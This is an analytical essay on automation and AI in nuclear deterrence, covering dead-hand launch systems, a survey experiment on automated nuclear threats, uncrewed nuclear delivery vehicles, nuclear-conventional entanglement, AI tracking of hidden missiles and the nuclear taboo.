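Suppose the machine also has a 0.1% chance each year of launching by mistake. The chance of getting through 30 years without a mistaken launch is 0.999^30, or about 97%. The state therefore accepts about a 3% chance of starting a nuclear war that nobody wanted in order to make its threat stronger. In the homeland case, it accepts that risk without gaining any deterrence.

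Whether automation is worth the risk in the case of the ally depends on how often the threat is needed. This example assumes one serious crisis in 30 years. If people decide whether to launch, the rival attacks and there is a 5% chance of nuclear use. With a machine that deters perfectly, the only danger is the 3% chance of nuclear use by mistake, so automation is slightly safer, and the ally also keeps its territory. But rivals miscalculate. If the rival attacked anyway, there would be a 30% chance of nuclear use, so even one failure of deterrence in every fifteen such crises would eliminate the safety advantage. If no serious crisis occurred in those 30 years, the machine would have added risk without any benefit.

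Leaders could reduce the risk by switching the machine on only in a crisis, as both the Soviet design and the American proposal provide. If it ran for ten days a year with the same daily chance of error, the risk over 30 years would be about 0.08% instead of 3%. Errors may be more likely in a crisis, but they would have to be about 36 times as likely per day to cancel the benefit, and nobody has the data to tell whether they would be.

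### A threat that the rival cannot check

The p in the formula is the rival's estimate, so a secret machine cannot raise it, although the machine can still launch by mistake. In the film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet leadership has built a doomsday machine but has not yet announced it when an American bomber's attack triggers it.

Perimeter had the same problem in reality. Yarynich and Bruce Blair had been writing about it since 1993, but former top officials at the State Department and the White House said they had never heard of it, according to *Mertvaya Ruka. Perfect* (2009), a blog post that reproduces part of Thompson's article. James Woolsey, a former CIA director, told Thompson that he hoped "the Soviets were more sensible than that". Lowther and McGiffin instead write that the United States learned of Perimeter and then signalled that it would not directly target the Soviet leadership.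 They give no date, and the two accounts are hard to reconcile unless very few Americans knew. The secrecy makes more sense if Soviet leaders wanted Perimeter mainly to reassure themselves that it was safe to wait.

Announcing an automated launch system can deter a rival only if the rival believes the announcement. A state could show off a bunker, a command missile or a successful test, but none of these would reveal whether the software was running on a given day, and engineers could change the software in minutes. If the state published the code and sensor locations as proof, it would also show an enemy what to jam, fake or destroy.

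An off switch further weakens the commitment to automated launch. Unlike a driver who has thrown away the steering wheel, a president who can return the system to manual mode can still change their mind. A rival might then attack, believing the president would switch the system off at the last moment. Removing the switch would make the threat more convincing, but it would also leave no way to stop the system from launching by mistake, which is a serious risk to take to gain credibility.

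A rival need not be certain that the machine is running, though. In the ally's case, a 20% belief is enough to raise p to the 10% threshold, since one-fifth of 30% plus four-fifths of 5% is 10%. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, make the point more generally, saying their argument holds as long as the target does not dismiss the claim as impossible. They suggest that a state could strengthen the claim with a demonstration, public statements that would be embarrassing to retract, or private messages. It might also stay deliberately vague. But if a 20% belief is enough, a state might do almost as well by bluffing, and rivals who suspected this would start to discount every such claim.

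### Would people give in to an automated threat?

Perimeter and the American proposal are both meant to deter an attack on the country that owns them. The machinery could work the same way for a state that has started a war and wants others to stay out. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) worry about this use in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, where they call Perimeter "fundamentally defensive" and contrast it with automation for offensive ends.

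Nuclear threats have usually worked poorly for taking territory or forcing concessions. A threat of suicidal retaliation is more believable from a country fighting for its survival than from one that wants a neighbour's territory, and the stigma against nuclear use makes the latter's threat even less believable. Pakistan sent troops into Indian-controlled Kashmir in 1999, apparently hoping that its nuclear weapons would make India accept the result. India fought back, and sceptics of nuclear coercion cite the case as a failure. Forcing a state to give something up (compellence) is also thought to be harder than persuading it not to act, because the state has to give in visibly.

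Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether automation would change this. Their scenario is set in 2030. The war in Ukraine has ended, and Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Vladimir Putin threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version, Putin would make the final decision. In the other, Russian AI would launch automatically if early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence have confirmed the order, and in the automated version the system is switched on.

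Schwartz and Horowitz ran the experiment three times, twice with samples of the public and once with Members of Parliament. Each person in the first public sample read one version of the threat, which stated explicitly that either Putin or a computer would have the final say. The researchers removed that statement for the second public sample because a real system might include an override. The Members of Parliament read both versions without the statement, in random order. All the differences below compare the automated threat with the one that left the decision to Putin.

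| | First public sample | Second public sample | MPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 800, September 2023 | About 1,060, February 2024 | 117, October 2024 |
| Estimated chance that Russia would carry out the threat | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |
| Willingness to back down | Higher | No significant difference | Support for defying Putin about 9 points lower |
| Estimated chance of an accidental launch | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

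In the first sample, 20% strongly opposed defying the automated threat, compared with 10.9% for the ordinary one. Even so, 42% to 47% supported defying Putin, depending on the version, and they probably thought he was bluffing.

The MPs' answers fit poorly with the theory that automation deters by making a threat more believable. They put the chance of nuclear use at about 39% in both versions, yet were less willing to defy Putin in the automated one. Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations. MPs may have been more cautious because they felt less sure of their estimate when a computer was involved. Or they may have thought they could more easily justify a retreat to voters by pointing to an unprecedented machine. Both are plausible, and the experiment cannot distinguish between them. The effect is also small in absolute terms. The nine-point difference amounts to about ten people in a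 sample of 117, and the difference on the full seven-point scale was 0.18.

In the 2025 version of the study, much of the threats' effect came from making them explicit, which a leader can do in a speech without automating launch. Respondents first read a vaguer warning that did not mention nuclear weapons. In the first public sample, 35% then thought Russian nuclear use more likely than not, and an explicit threat of either kind raised that to 56%. Support for defying Putin fell from 54% to 45%. Among MPs, too, most of the rise in the estimated chance of nuclear use came from making the threat explicit.

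Explicit threats also backfired in some ways. Compared with the vague warning, they made the public see Russia as more threatening. They also made people more willing to increase defence spending significantly and less willing to give up Britain's nuclear weapons. Schwartz and Horowitz had expected automated threats to provoke a stronger reaction than ordinary explicit ones, but found no significant difference. Any nuclear threat provoked such strong feelings that automation may have had little room to intensify them. An aggressor would gain any concession immediately but would not face the rearmament until years after the crisis.

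The study told respondents as a fact that the machine was on, so it skipped the hardest step for a real coercer, which is convincing an opponent of this. In a real crisis, intelligence agencies might disagree about whether the machine was on, and ministers could try to disable it, offer talks or issue a counter-threat. The respondents could only say what they would support. Schwartz and Horowitz write in their August 2026 article that automated threats were more credible and made respondents more willing to back down. The first public sample supports both findings, but each of the other two samples supports only one.

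The experiments therefore give reason to worry that automation might tempt an aggressor. They offer little support for an American dead hand, because they did not test whether automation would deter a nuclear attack on a country that could already retaliate.

### Nuclear weapons without crews

A state can also leave the launch decision to people but remove the crew from the vehicle that carries the weapon. The best-known example is Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo large enough to carry a nuclear warhead across an ocean. President Putin unveiled it in 2018, and in October 2025 he announced that it had been launched from a submarine and had run on its reactor in a test. Outsiders have been unable to confirm how well it works. Schwartz and Horowitz list such underwater drones and nuclear-powered cruise missiles among the weapons Russia is developing to get around missile defences.

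The main attractions of uncrewed delivery are survivability and endurance. Without a crew that needs food, air and sleep, a vehicle can be smaller than a crewed submarine and stay out longer. If it is hard to find, it adds to its owner's ability to retaliate. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that a state might also keep nuclear-armed drones in the air for long periods to signal resolve. They add that a regime that fears a coup could use automation to keep its nuclear weapons in the hands of a few trusted people.

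Poseidon probably adds little to Russian deterrence. Russia already has enough missiles on land and at sea to overwhelm any existing defence, so p and L are both very high, as in the homeland case. Russian planners may be insuring against a much better American defence in future. The weapon's slowness helps stability in one way, since a torpedo that takes days to arrive is useless for destroying an enemy's missiles in a surprise attack.

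The same slowness makes recall important. At an illustrative speed of 90 kilometres an hour, a vehicle would need 100 hours to travel 9,000 kilometres. Leaders could agree a ceasefire on the second day and then have to stop a weapon that was still two days from its target. A ballistic missile cannot be recalled either, but its flight lasts only about half an hour. Reaching an underwater vehicle with a recall order would be difficult because seawater blocks most radio signals, and the very low frequencies that penetrate it carry little data and reach only limited depths. The vehicle could come up on a schedule to listen, but it would risk being found.

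The always/never dilemma arises again because designers would have to decide in advance what the vehicle does if it receives no signal. If it continues, a broken antenna could make the attack impossible to stop, with no crew aboard who might notice the fault. If it turns back or disables itself, an enemy could defeat it by jamming the signal.

Loss of contact would also be routine. Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten armed vehicles were on patrol, each lost contact five times a year, and the software handled one in 10,000 of these episodes dangerously. Over 30 years there would be 1,500 episodes and about a 14% chance that at least one would be dangerous, so even a very reliable vehicle might not be reliable enough. The owner could avoid most of the problem by keeping the vehicles aboard a crewed submarine until someone ordered an attack, or by locking the warhead until a code arrived.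 Either measure gives up some of the endurance that made the vehicle attractive.

A rival could also capture an uncrewed delivery vehicle. In December 2016 a Chinese navy ship seized an American underwater research drone in the South China Sea while the drone's mother ship was nearby, and China returned it within days. Seizing a crewed vessel would have been a far more serious act. A rival that found a nuclear-armed drone might be tempted to take it too, and the owner would have to decide quickly whether to fight for the warhead and its secrets or give them up. Horowitz and colleagues also warn that an enemy could hack an uncrewed vehicle or that its operators could lose control of it.

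Crews don't prevent all accidents. The United States has had about three dozen accidents involving nuclear weapons since 1950, according to War on the Rocks, and several were crashes of crewed bombers. None caused a nuclear explosion, which Lowther and McGiffin credit to safety features built into the weapons. An uncrewed vehicle could carry warheads with the same features, but it would have no one on board to report what had gone wrong, secure the weapon or choose where to ditch.

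American policy on crews for nuclear bombers has to be inferred mostly from practice and official statements. The B-52 and the B-2, the two bombers that now have a nuclear role, both fly with crews. The Air Force has said that the design of their successor, the B-21, could accommodate flight with or without a crew. In 2016 General Robin Rand, who then led Air Force Global Strike Command, said that he planned for a crewed aircraft and particularly wanted a person in the loop for nuclear missions. The Air Force has announced no plan to fly the B-21 on those missions without a crew. A later commander could change this practice and preference more easily than a law, and could do so without breaking a promise that humans will decide on nuclear use.

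The practice has never meant that a person controls the weapon all the way to the target. Lowther and McGiffin describe a dead man's switch on early B-52s that would detonate the bombs if the crew were incapacitated and the aircraft sank below a set altitude. Today a B-52 crew can turn back at any time before release, and commanders can recall them. But the bomber's nuclear cruise missiles have a range of more than 1,500 miles, and once the crew has released one, nobody can call it back during a flight of perhaps two or three hours.

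## Is it enough to keep AI out of nuclear command?

Even if a government kept a crew in every bomber and banned AI from every nuclear command post, AI in conventional forces could still help turn a conventional war into a nuclear crisis. Conventional forces use AI to choose targets, sort intelligence and look for hidden weapons. Their strikes may damage satellites that nuclear forces also need. The intelligence shapes what a president believes about a rival, and the searches might find the missiles and submarines that the rival relies on for retaliation.

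### A blinded satellite

James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment has done much to explain how an attack on shared equipment could lead to nuclear war. Acton (2019), in *The Weapons Making Nuclear War More Likely*, gives the example of a war between NATO and Russia:

1. Russia fires short-range ballistic missiles with conventional warheads at NATO forces.
2. American early-warning satellites, which also watch for nuclear attacks, detect the launches and help missile defences to intercept them.
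3. Russia attacks the satellites so that its conventional missiles can get through. American intelligence has warned that Russia is developing ground-based lasers for this purpose.
4. The United States is now less able to detect nuclear missiles, and its leaders fear that Russia blinded the satellites to prepare a nuclear attack.

Russia has no nuclear purpose at any point in this sequence. Acton (2019) calls such strikes "incidental attacks" in *For Better or for Worse*. In its 2018 nuclear policy review, the United States threatened to consider using nuclear weapons against any state that attacked its nuclear command system, even if that state had not used nuclear weapons first.

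*Escalation Through Entanglement* (Acton, 2018) describes three ways an incidental attack could lead to escalation. In crisis instability, a state fears losing its nuclear forces and sees a reason to use them early. In "misinterpreted warning", a state mistakes a conventional strike for preparation for a nuclear one, as in the satellite example. The third, the "damage-limitation window", comes from American plans to destroy as many enemy nuclear weapons as possible in a nuclear war. Those plans depend on working sensors and communications, and leaders who expect to lose these systems might think they have to act before the war turns nuclear. Acton later added that such an operation would almost certainly fail against Russia or China, but that political leaders might not fully understand this.

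Acton's argument does not depend on AI, but AI could make incidental attacks more likely. A targeting program that ranks sites by their value to the enemy's conventional defences would put a warning radar near the top. It would not account for the radar's nuclear role unless someone had recorded it, and targeting records can go out of date, as the Minab strike showed. Acton also warns that a state could mistake cyber espionage against its warning system for a destructive attack. Software that probes networks automatically would probably increase the number of such intrusions that defenders have to interpret.

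The next table uses invented figures to illustrate how alarmed a president should be when a warning satellite fails. It covers 1,000 wars, in ten of which Russia is preparing a nuclear attack. If Russia is preparing one, it strikes the satellite 90% of the time. If it is not, it strikes a shared satellite 30% of the time and mistakenly strikes a satellite with only a nuclear role 0.5% of the time.

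| Satellite's role | Strikes before a nuclear attack | Other strikes | Chance that a strike means nuclear attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear and conventional | 9 | 297 | 3% |
| Nuclear only | 9 | 5 | 64% |

A strike on the shared satellite is much more common, but it is a much weaker sign of nuclear war, so a president who knew this would have good reason to stay calm. That supports Acton's simplest remedy, teaching defence officials that an enemy may hit such equipment for conventional reasons. But staying calm does not restore the warning lost in the strike. The table also shows a danger of separation, since a mistaken strike on a purely nuclear satellite would look far more like the start of a nuclear war.

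### The case against Acton

In *Are Dual-Capable Weapon Systems Destabilizing?*, an Atlantic Council brief, Kroenig and Massa (2021) ask why a leader in this position would choose a nuclear attack. They think most theories of entanglement rest on the idea of "use it or lose it", in which a state fires its nuclear weapons because it expects to lose them. They call this a false dilemma. The leader could surrender, negotiate, retaliate with conventional weapons, send submarines to sea or move mobile missiles into hiding. Almost any of these would be better than a nuclear strike on a country that can retaliate, because that would invite the attack the leader feared.

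Kroenig and Massa see little more sense in a limited strike with one or two weapons. Such a strike pressures an enemy mainly through the threat of further strikes, and a state about to lose its arsenal cannot make that threat convincingly.

Kroenig and Massa also doubt that a defender would have time to launch before an attack arrived. A bomber flying at 1,000 kilometres an hour and detected 100 kilometres away would arrive in six minutes. In that time the defender would have to identify it, inform the leadership, reach a decision and launch. They concede that automated responses, or launch authority delegated in advance, could make this physically possible, but they write that no nuclear state has such a plan. This part of their argument therefore depends on nuclear command staying slow, and software that sped up warning and planning would remove some of that delay.

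Their historical evidence is that states have used dual-purpose weapons for decades without causing nuclear escalation. Soviet pilots fought nuclear-capable American bombers over Korea. India flew nuclear-capable Mirage aircraft against Pakistani forces in 1999, and again in later clashes. In 1991 the American-led coalition wrecked Iraq's command system, but Saddam Hussein did not use his chemical weapons.

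Most of these cases show only that states did not mistake a dual-purpose aircraft for a nuclear attack. They are much weaker evidence of how a state would react to losing its warning satellites. Iraq lost its command system but had no nuclear weapons, and Kroenig and Massa acknowledge that nobody has carried out a blinding attack on a nuclear state's command system. The record is short even for aircraft. If six comparable crises passed without escalation, the risk in each could still have been as high as 39%, because at that risk all six would pass without escalation about 5% of the time.

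Kroenig and Massa are persuasive about a deliberate, all-out first strike, but the danger in Acton's satellite example doesn't depend on one. A president who suspected the worst might first put bombers on alert and disperse them, and Russia might do the same. Kroenig and Massa list nuclear alerts and veiled threats among the alternatives to a launch, and they accept as plausible that alerts or delegated authority could raise the risk of an accidental detonation. An incidental attack would therefore probably lead to alerts rather than a launch. The main danger would then be an accident or a false warning while both sides were on alert, when sensor errors do the most harm.

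Kroenig and Massa also argue that entanglement can be stabilising. An attacker who hopes to disarm China has more to destroy if any of its medium-range missiles might be nuclear. Rivals may also avoid attacking shared equipment because the risk is so high. NATO used this idea in the 1950s, when the United States gave nuclear artillery to infantry units on the expected Soviet invasion route through West Germany.

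But shared equipment can deter only an attacker who knows it is shared. Soviet generals almost certainly understood why nuclear artillery was in their path, but a planning team that approves hundreds of software-generated targets a day might not notice that one of them also serves the enemy's nuclear forces.

### One picture of the war

Conventional intelligence can mislead a president even if the nuclear warning system works perfectly. *Surveillance, Situational Awareness, and Warning at the Conventional-Strategic Interface*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how nuclear warning used to be largely separate from the surveillance of conventional forces. An enemy fighting a conventional war gained little by attacking the warning systems, and doing so would have clearly signalled the start of a nuclear war. Better sensors, machine learning and faster computers now combine the two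 into a single picture. CSIS considers the combined system far more capable than the old ones, but its picture harder to interpret near the nuclear threshold.

In another of Acton's examples, China disperses lorry-mounted DF-26 missiles, which can carry nuclear or conventional warheads. These missiles are nuclear-armed, but the United States believes they are conventional and attacks them. China might then fire its remaining nuclear missiles before it loses them too.

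An image-recognition model could correctly identify every lorry as a DF-26 launcher but be unable to tell whether the warheads were nuclear or conventional. If the commander's map then showed "conventional missile unit", the president would approve a strike without knowing about the nuclear risk. A ban on AI in nuclear command would not cover the model, the map or the strike. Marking such launchers "warhead unknown" and requiring a senior official to approve any attack on them would help more, although China could then protect its conventional missiles by keeping it unclear which launchers carry nuclear warheads.

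The Pentagon is trying to bring nuclear and conventional command closer together through Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2), its plan to connect sensors and forces across all the armed services. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes the plan's three pillars as "sense", "make sense" and "act". AI belongs mainly to "make sense", where it organises and analyses incoming data so that commanders can decide faster. The fourth of the strategy's five lines of effort is to integrate NC3 with the joint network. A later version of the plan extends the network to allies.

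Planners want these connections for practical reasons. A commander who moves bombers or attacks an enemy radar needs to know how that might affect the nuclear balance, and a president deciding on nuclear use needs to know how the conventional war is going. Shared equipment is also cheaper. But Acton points out that cost-cutting since the Cold War has left the American nuclear command system with fewer backups, so each shared satellite or radar now matters more.

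Kroenig and Massa explain that full separation would require the United States to eliminate, convert or hold back most of its strategic bombers, fighters and cruise missiles, because so many of them can perform both nuclear and conventional missions. If it also avoided attacking the enemy's dual-purpose equipment, it would give up a large part of its target list, since Russia and China rely heavily on dual-purpose missiles and command systems. Kroenig and Massa consider the risk too small to justify these sacrifices.

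Acton's remedies are more modest and would avoid most of that cost. A senior official could review war plans, purchases and crisis decisions for the risk of an incidental attack. Designers could build command networks that an enemy has less reason to attack or that are more likely to survive an attack. In a war over the Baltic states, where NATO has few troops, American forces would probably have to strike command sites deep inside Russia to gain time for reinforcements. A larger peacetime force there would reduce the need for those strikes, although Russia would see it as provocative.

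### Could AI find the hidden weapons?

If a rival could use AI to find a state's mobile missiles and submarines, the state would have less reason to wait out a doubtful warning of attack, even if neither country used AI in its command system.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that AI-based intelligence may make it much easier to locate warheads, land-based missiles and submarines. CISSM, a security research centre at the University of Maryland, summarises a more cautious study by its researchers Steve Fetter and Jay Sankaran. They think radar satellites combined with machine learning could in theory track mobile missiles and reduce a rival's confidence in its second strike. But they think new technologies are unlikely to give any country a lasting strategic advantage, and they warn that a country that ignores the limits of these technologies could become overconfident.

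Radar satellites can take images through cloud and in darkness, and a trained model can search those images far faster than human analysts can. The time between images is a harder limit on tracking a mobile launcher, because the launcher can move before the next image is taken. The next table is calculated for a launcher that can drive at 40 kilometres an hour in any direction.

| Time since the last image | Distance it could have driven | Area to search |
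|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 40 km | 5,000 sq km |
| 30 minutes | 20 km | 1,260 sq km |
| 5 minutes | 3.3 km | 35 sq km |
| 1 minute | 0.7 km | 1.4 sq km |

Halving the gap cuts the area to a quarter, but that requires more satellites rather than better software. AI can help by ruling out places a heavy lorry could not reach and by predicting which roads it would take. But an intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, so an attacker who knew the launcher's exact position at the moment of firing could still miss it by 20 kilometres. The attacker would need to track the launcher continuously and redirect the weapon in flight, or fire from much closer. Launchers can also hide under roofs or in tunnels, and China has an extensive tunnel network for its missiles.

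A disarming strike would also have to destroy nearly everything. Suppose a country has 100 launchers and an attacker has a 95% chance of finding and destroying each one. If the outcomes are independent, about five launchers will survive, and the chance of destroying all 100 is only 0.6%. Even at 99% per launcher, the chance of destroying them all is only 37%. But the outcomes might not be independent. One flaw in how the launchers are hidden could expose them all, and one good decoy could cause the model to fail everywhere.

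Submarines are harder still to find, because water absorbs radar and most light within a short distance. Sound carries much further, but a quiet submarine makes little of it and the sea is noisy. AI can help pick out a faint pattern in the noise. If an underwater sensor could detect a submarine 5 kilometres away (an invented figure), it would take about 64,000 sensors to cover a patrol area of 5 million square kilometres. If better software doubled the range, about 16,000 would be enough, but somebody would still have to build, power and maintain them, and each would need a way to report from under water.

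An attacker might instead wait outside a submarine's home port and follow it to sea with underwater drones. This avoids searching the open ocean, but the drones have to keep up for weeks. If they lost contact with a submarine moving at 10 kilometres an hour, after one day it could be anywhere in an area of about 180,000 square kilometres.

The danger also depends on how many weapons a country has hidden. Britain keeps one submarine on constant patrol, so an enemy that found it would have found the whole force at sea. If the chance of tracking any one submarine were 5%, the chance of tracking five at once would be about 1 in 3 million, as long as each hid in a different way. Tracking is therefore a greater threat to small nuclear forces than to the American or Russian ones.

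Today's large nuclear forces look secure. Acton has long held that the United States could not eliminate Russia's or China's second-strike capability in the foreseeable future. *Modeling the Performance of the Burevestnik Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile* (2026) reports that experts see no imminent collapse in Russia's ability to retaliate. That judgement concerns American missile defences rather than tracking, but the two threats would add up, because defences would have fewer missiles to intercept if tracking had already helped destroy some of them.

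The longer-term argument is that AI could speed up science enough for a rival to find a way to detect missile submarines long before anyone could replace them. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) points out that builders began the first of the new Columbia-class missile submarines in 2020 and expect to finish it in 2031, and that the class should serve until late in the century. Such a breakthrough is possible, but it depends on discoveries that nobody has yet made. Navies can also respond without building a new submarine, by changing patrol routes, adding decoys or making more noise elsewhere. AI could help them find their own weaknesses before a rival does.

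An attacker who cannot find the weapons could still cut their command links. In *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, Arceneaux (2023) argues that scholars who think a secure second strike is easy to obtain have overlooked weaknesses in the command system.

Fear of tracking could be destabilising even if tracking doesn't work. A government that thought its missiles could be tracked might disperse them earlier, delegate launch authority or plan to fire on warning of an attack. Because tracking programmes are secret, it would have to guess how good its rival's was, and a cautious government would guess high.

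### Splitting the satellites

The United States has been trying to separate the nuclear and conventional uses of one important shared system, the satellites that carry protected military communications. *Reversal of nuclear-conventional entanglement in outer space* (2023) traces the decision to a series of Air Force choices between 2017 and 2019. The current satellites are five Milstars, launched from 1994 to 2003, and six newer Advanced Extremely High Frequency (AEHF) satellites, launched from 2010 to 2020. They connect the president to missile crews and submarines but also serve ordinary ships and aircraft.

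The replacements will divide this work. Evolved Strategic Satcom (ESS) will carry nuclear orders and leaders' conference calls, and its satellites must keep working during a nuclear war. Protected Tactical Satcom (PTS) will serve conventional forces, with nearly 20 times the data rate but no protection against nuclear effects. Each system will use its own signals, encryption and ground terminals. The requirements for ESS did not include the tactical signal, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019).

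Fear of nuclear escalation was one argument for the split, but it probably did not decide the matter. Between 2010 and 2016, officials proposed the split but failed to persuade the Pentagon's leaders. According to *Reversal of nuclear-conventional entanglement in outer space*, it went ahead after reforms moved some purchasing decisions away from those leaders. Supporters also expected it to save money and bring in new technology sooner. An important step towards separation therefore happened without a clear decision at the top about nuclear risk, and a later purchasing reform could reverse it in the same way.

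Separation may also make a war in space more likely. An enemy that hesitates to attack a shared satellite may feel free to attack a purely conventional one. If it can't tell the two kinds apart, it might destroy a nuclear satellite by mistake. The strategist Elbridge Colby has therefore suggested openly identifying the nuclear satellites, which he compares to "painting red" part of the fleet. An enemy would then know which satellites to avoid, but also which to attack if it wanted a nuclear war.

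Putting nuclear and tactical communications on separate satellites also removes a backup. Nuclear forces' terminals will not be able to receive messages through the tactical satellites, PTS, so PTS could not take over if an enemy destroyed the ESS satellites. The nuclear forces would have to rely on other routes, such as aircraft and ground transmitters.

The nuclear half of the plan is under contract. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space Force Awards $2.4B Contract for New Nuclear Command and Control Satellites* reports that Boeing won the first ESS order in July 2025, for two satellites with an option for two more. The order is worth $2.8 billion, according to the article's text. Boeing expects to deliver the satellites by 2031. The Space Force hopes to have a first working capability by 2032, a year later than planned in 2023. It expects the satellites alone to eventually cost about $12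 billion.

The tactical half has changed more. Planners once expected it to enter service as early as 2024. But GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) reports that in June 2025 the Air Force cancelled a planned contract for the main satellites, because it wanted lower costs and faster results. It replaced that programme with several smaller ones:

- Two prototypes should launch in the first half of the fiscal year that began in October 2026, about a year late. They have a design life of five years.
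- An improved prototype will launch no earlier than fiscal 2030, under a $398 million contract that Space Systems Command's *Space Force expands Protected Tactical Satellite Communications through new prototype contract* announced.
- A fleet of 24 satellites based on commercial designs should begin launching in 2028. GAO's figures imply a total cost of about $3.6 billion.

The Pentagon still plans to put nuclear and conventional communications on separate satellites, but it has not yet done so. If war broke out in 2028, American nuclear orders and conventional messages would still travel through the same AEHF satellites, though a few tactical satellites might carry some of the conventional traffic. It is unclear how much extra the split costs, because the Pentagon had to replace the old satellites anyway.

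Warning satellites would be much harder to split. Nuclear and conventional messages can use different satellites because the sender knows which is which. A warning satellite detects a rocket's heat, which does not reveal whether the warhead is nuclear. The United States could build a second set of satellites for missile defence and promise not to use the nuclear-warning satellites for it, but an enemy would have little reason to believe that promise in wartime.

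The more practical course is to rely on large numbers of satellites. The trade publication MeriTalk reports that there are now six dedicated warning satellites in high orbit, with two more sensors aboard classified satellites, and that the next generation will have only four satellites. The Pentagon is adding many others closer to Earth. It began launching its first low-orbit tracking satellites meant for operational use in September 2025, according to GAO's *Can DOD's Ambitious New Missile Threat Tracking System Deliver?*, which puts the fleet's cost at $35 billion through fiscal 2029. Each satellite will need replacing after about five years. Another group, in medium orbit, should start launching in May 2027, eight months late.

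These fleets would reduce the damage from an incidental attack, but they would also add shared sensors. JADC2 would connect nuclear and conventional systems on the ground, even though ESS and PTS are meant to keep them apart in space. Engineers could limit the connection with one-way links, which would let missile defence crews receive warning data without giving their software a path back into nuclear command, but the enemy would still have a conventional reason to attack the satellites.

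## How does the stigma against nuclear use bear on the choice?

States can separate nuclear from conventional war physically, by putting their messages on different satellites, but people also separate the two in their minds by treating nuclear weapons as unlike any others. No state has exploded a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, and many scholars credit a stigma against nuclear use for at least part of that record. If they are right, a government deciding whether to bring AI into nuclear command should consider how doing so would affect the stigma, as well as warning times and error rates. The effect on the stigma depends on what has restrained leaders so far, which scholars disagree about.

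### Three accounts of non-use

Few people expected nuclear weapons to go unused for so long after 1945. In his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, Schelling (2005) recalled that in 1960 the novelist C. P. Snow had called nuclear war within a decade a "mathematical certainty" unless the nuclear powers drastically cut their arsenals. Schelling was unsure whether the sixty years since Hiroshima were an achievement or good luck, and the length of the record cannot settle the question. If the risk of nuclear use had been 1% every year, the chance of getting through the 81 years to 2026 without it would still have been about 44%. Better evidence comes from how leaders reasoned, and from wars in which they had a military motive to use nuclear weapons and little retaliation to fear.

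The political scientist Nina Tannenwald thinks that a taboo has restrained the use of nuclear weapons. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *What Is the Nuclear Taboo and Is Putin About to Break It?* quotes her definition of a taboo as "a particularly forceful kind of normative prohibition" against behaviour that people regard as dangerous. Her *Stigmatizing the Bomb* (2005) argues that revulsion now attaches to every nuclear weapon, including small ones meant for the battlefield, and that uses some American officials once thought plausible have become practically unthinkable. She credits antinuclear movements, states without nuclear weapons and the United Nations with building the stigma, and thinks the stalemate between the superpowers helped. In an interview for Foreign Policy In Focus' *Does the Taboo Against the Use of Nuclear Weapons Only Increase Their Allure?*, she also credited the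 conscience of individual leaders.

Her evidence includes the Korean War. As *Nuclear Shibboleths* (Goddard and Larkin, 2025) summarises it, many in the Eisenhower administration believed atomic weapons could halt China's counteroffensive, but Eisenhower held back because of how the public at home and abroad might respond. That response would have hurt him whether or not he felt revulsion himself.

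T. V. Paul, another political scientist, therefore speaks of a tradition of non-use, which is weaker than a taboo. Leaders follow it out of interest and concern for their reputation, and can reconsider when their interests change. In Allison's summary of Paul's view, in *Emerging Challenges to Strategic Stability*, leaders rejected nuclear use because its disadvantages outweighed any benefit. One disadvantage is that a state that uses a nuclear weapon sets a precedent, making it easier for others to use one later, perhaps against that state. Tannenwald's and Paul's accounts overlap, because a leader who uses nuclear weapons will face public anger only if the public thinks nuclear use is wrong.

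Schelling thought the restraint worked as a convention, and that nuclear weapons are different largely because everyone perceives them as different. He pointed out that by about 1960 engineers could make a nuclear weapon with a smaller yield than the largest conventional explosives. Some military planners thought the taboo should not cover these small weapons, but it did. A line between nuclear and non-nuclear weapons is useful in war because two enemies can recognise it without talking to each other. They could hardly agree on a limit of five kilotons in the middle of a battle, and if one side used six, the other would have to guess the new limit.

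In the *Wall Street Journal*, Schelling (2005) listed wars that nuclear-armed states fought without using their nuclear weapons. In 1973 the Israeli prime minister, Golda Meir, did not authorise their use against Egyptian armies that had crossed the Suez Canal, although no civilians were nearby. Margaret Thatcher did not consider them against Argentine ships in the Falklands war. The Soviet Union lost a long war in Afghanistan without using them.

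The Israeli and British cases are especially useful as evidence of a taboo because so few civilians were at risk. A leader might refuse to destroy a city out of respect for the laws of war, without any particular aversion to nuclear weapons, but that reason hardly applies to an army in the desert or a ship at sea. These cases still don't prove that a taboo existed, since Egypt had a nuclear-armed patron in the Soviet Union and Britain won its war with conventional weapons.

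The three accounts differ most when a nuclear strike seems likely to do little harm and carry little risk. Suppose a planner offered a president a small strike that would kill ten people and probably bring no retaliation. On Paul's account, the main remaining reasons for restraint would be reputation and precedent. On Tannenwald's, the president should still find the idea repugnant. On Schelling's, the number of deaths would hardly matter, because even the smallest strike would destroy the line against nuclear use that everyone had relied on.

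### The argument for keeping nuclear decisions separate

An essay from the British think tank Chatham House comes closest to framing the choice as integration or separation, but it does not discuss AI. In the essay, integration means merging nuclear and conventional war plans and threats. Most countries long regarded nuclear use as a distinct and dramatic step with unpredictable consequences, and that uncertainty helped deter them. According to the essay, some officials and scholars now see a strike with a low-yield weapon as just one step up from a large conventional attack. In 2016 Robert Scher, a US assistant secretary of defence, testified about efforts to merge the two kinds of war plan.

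Chatham House makes two main objections. The first is that nobody can be sure of controlling a war once it turns nuclear, because rivals may misread each other's signals and plans. The second is that later leaders will inherit a policy written for extreme cases, and they may have a much lower threshold for what counts as extreme. The essay recommends starker lines that keep nuclear weapons exceptional.

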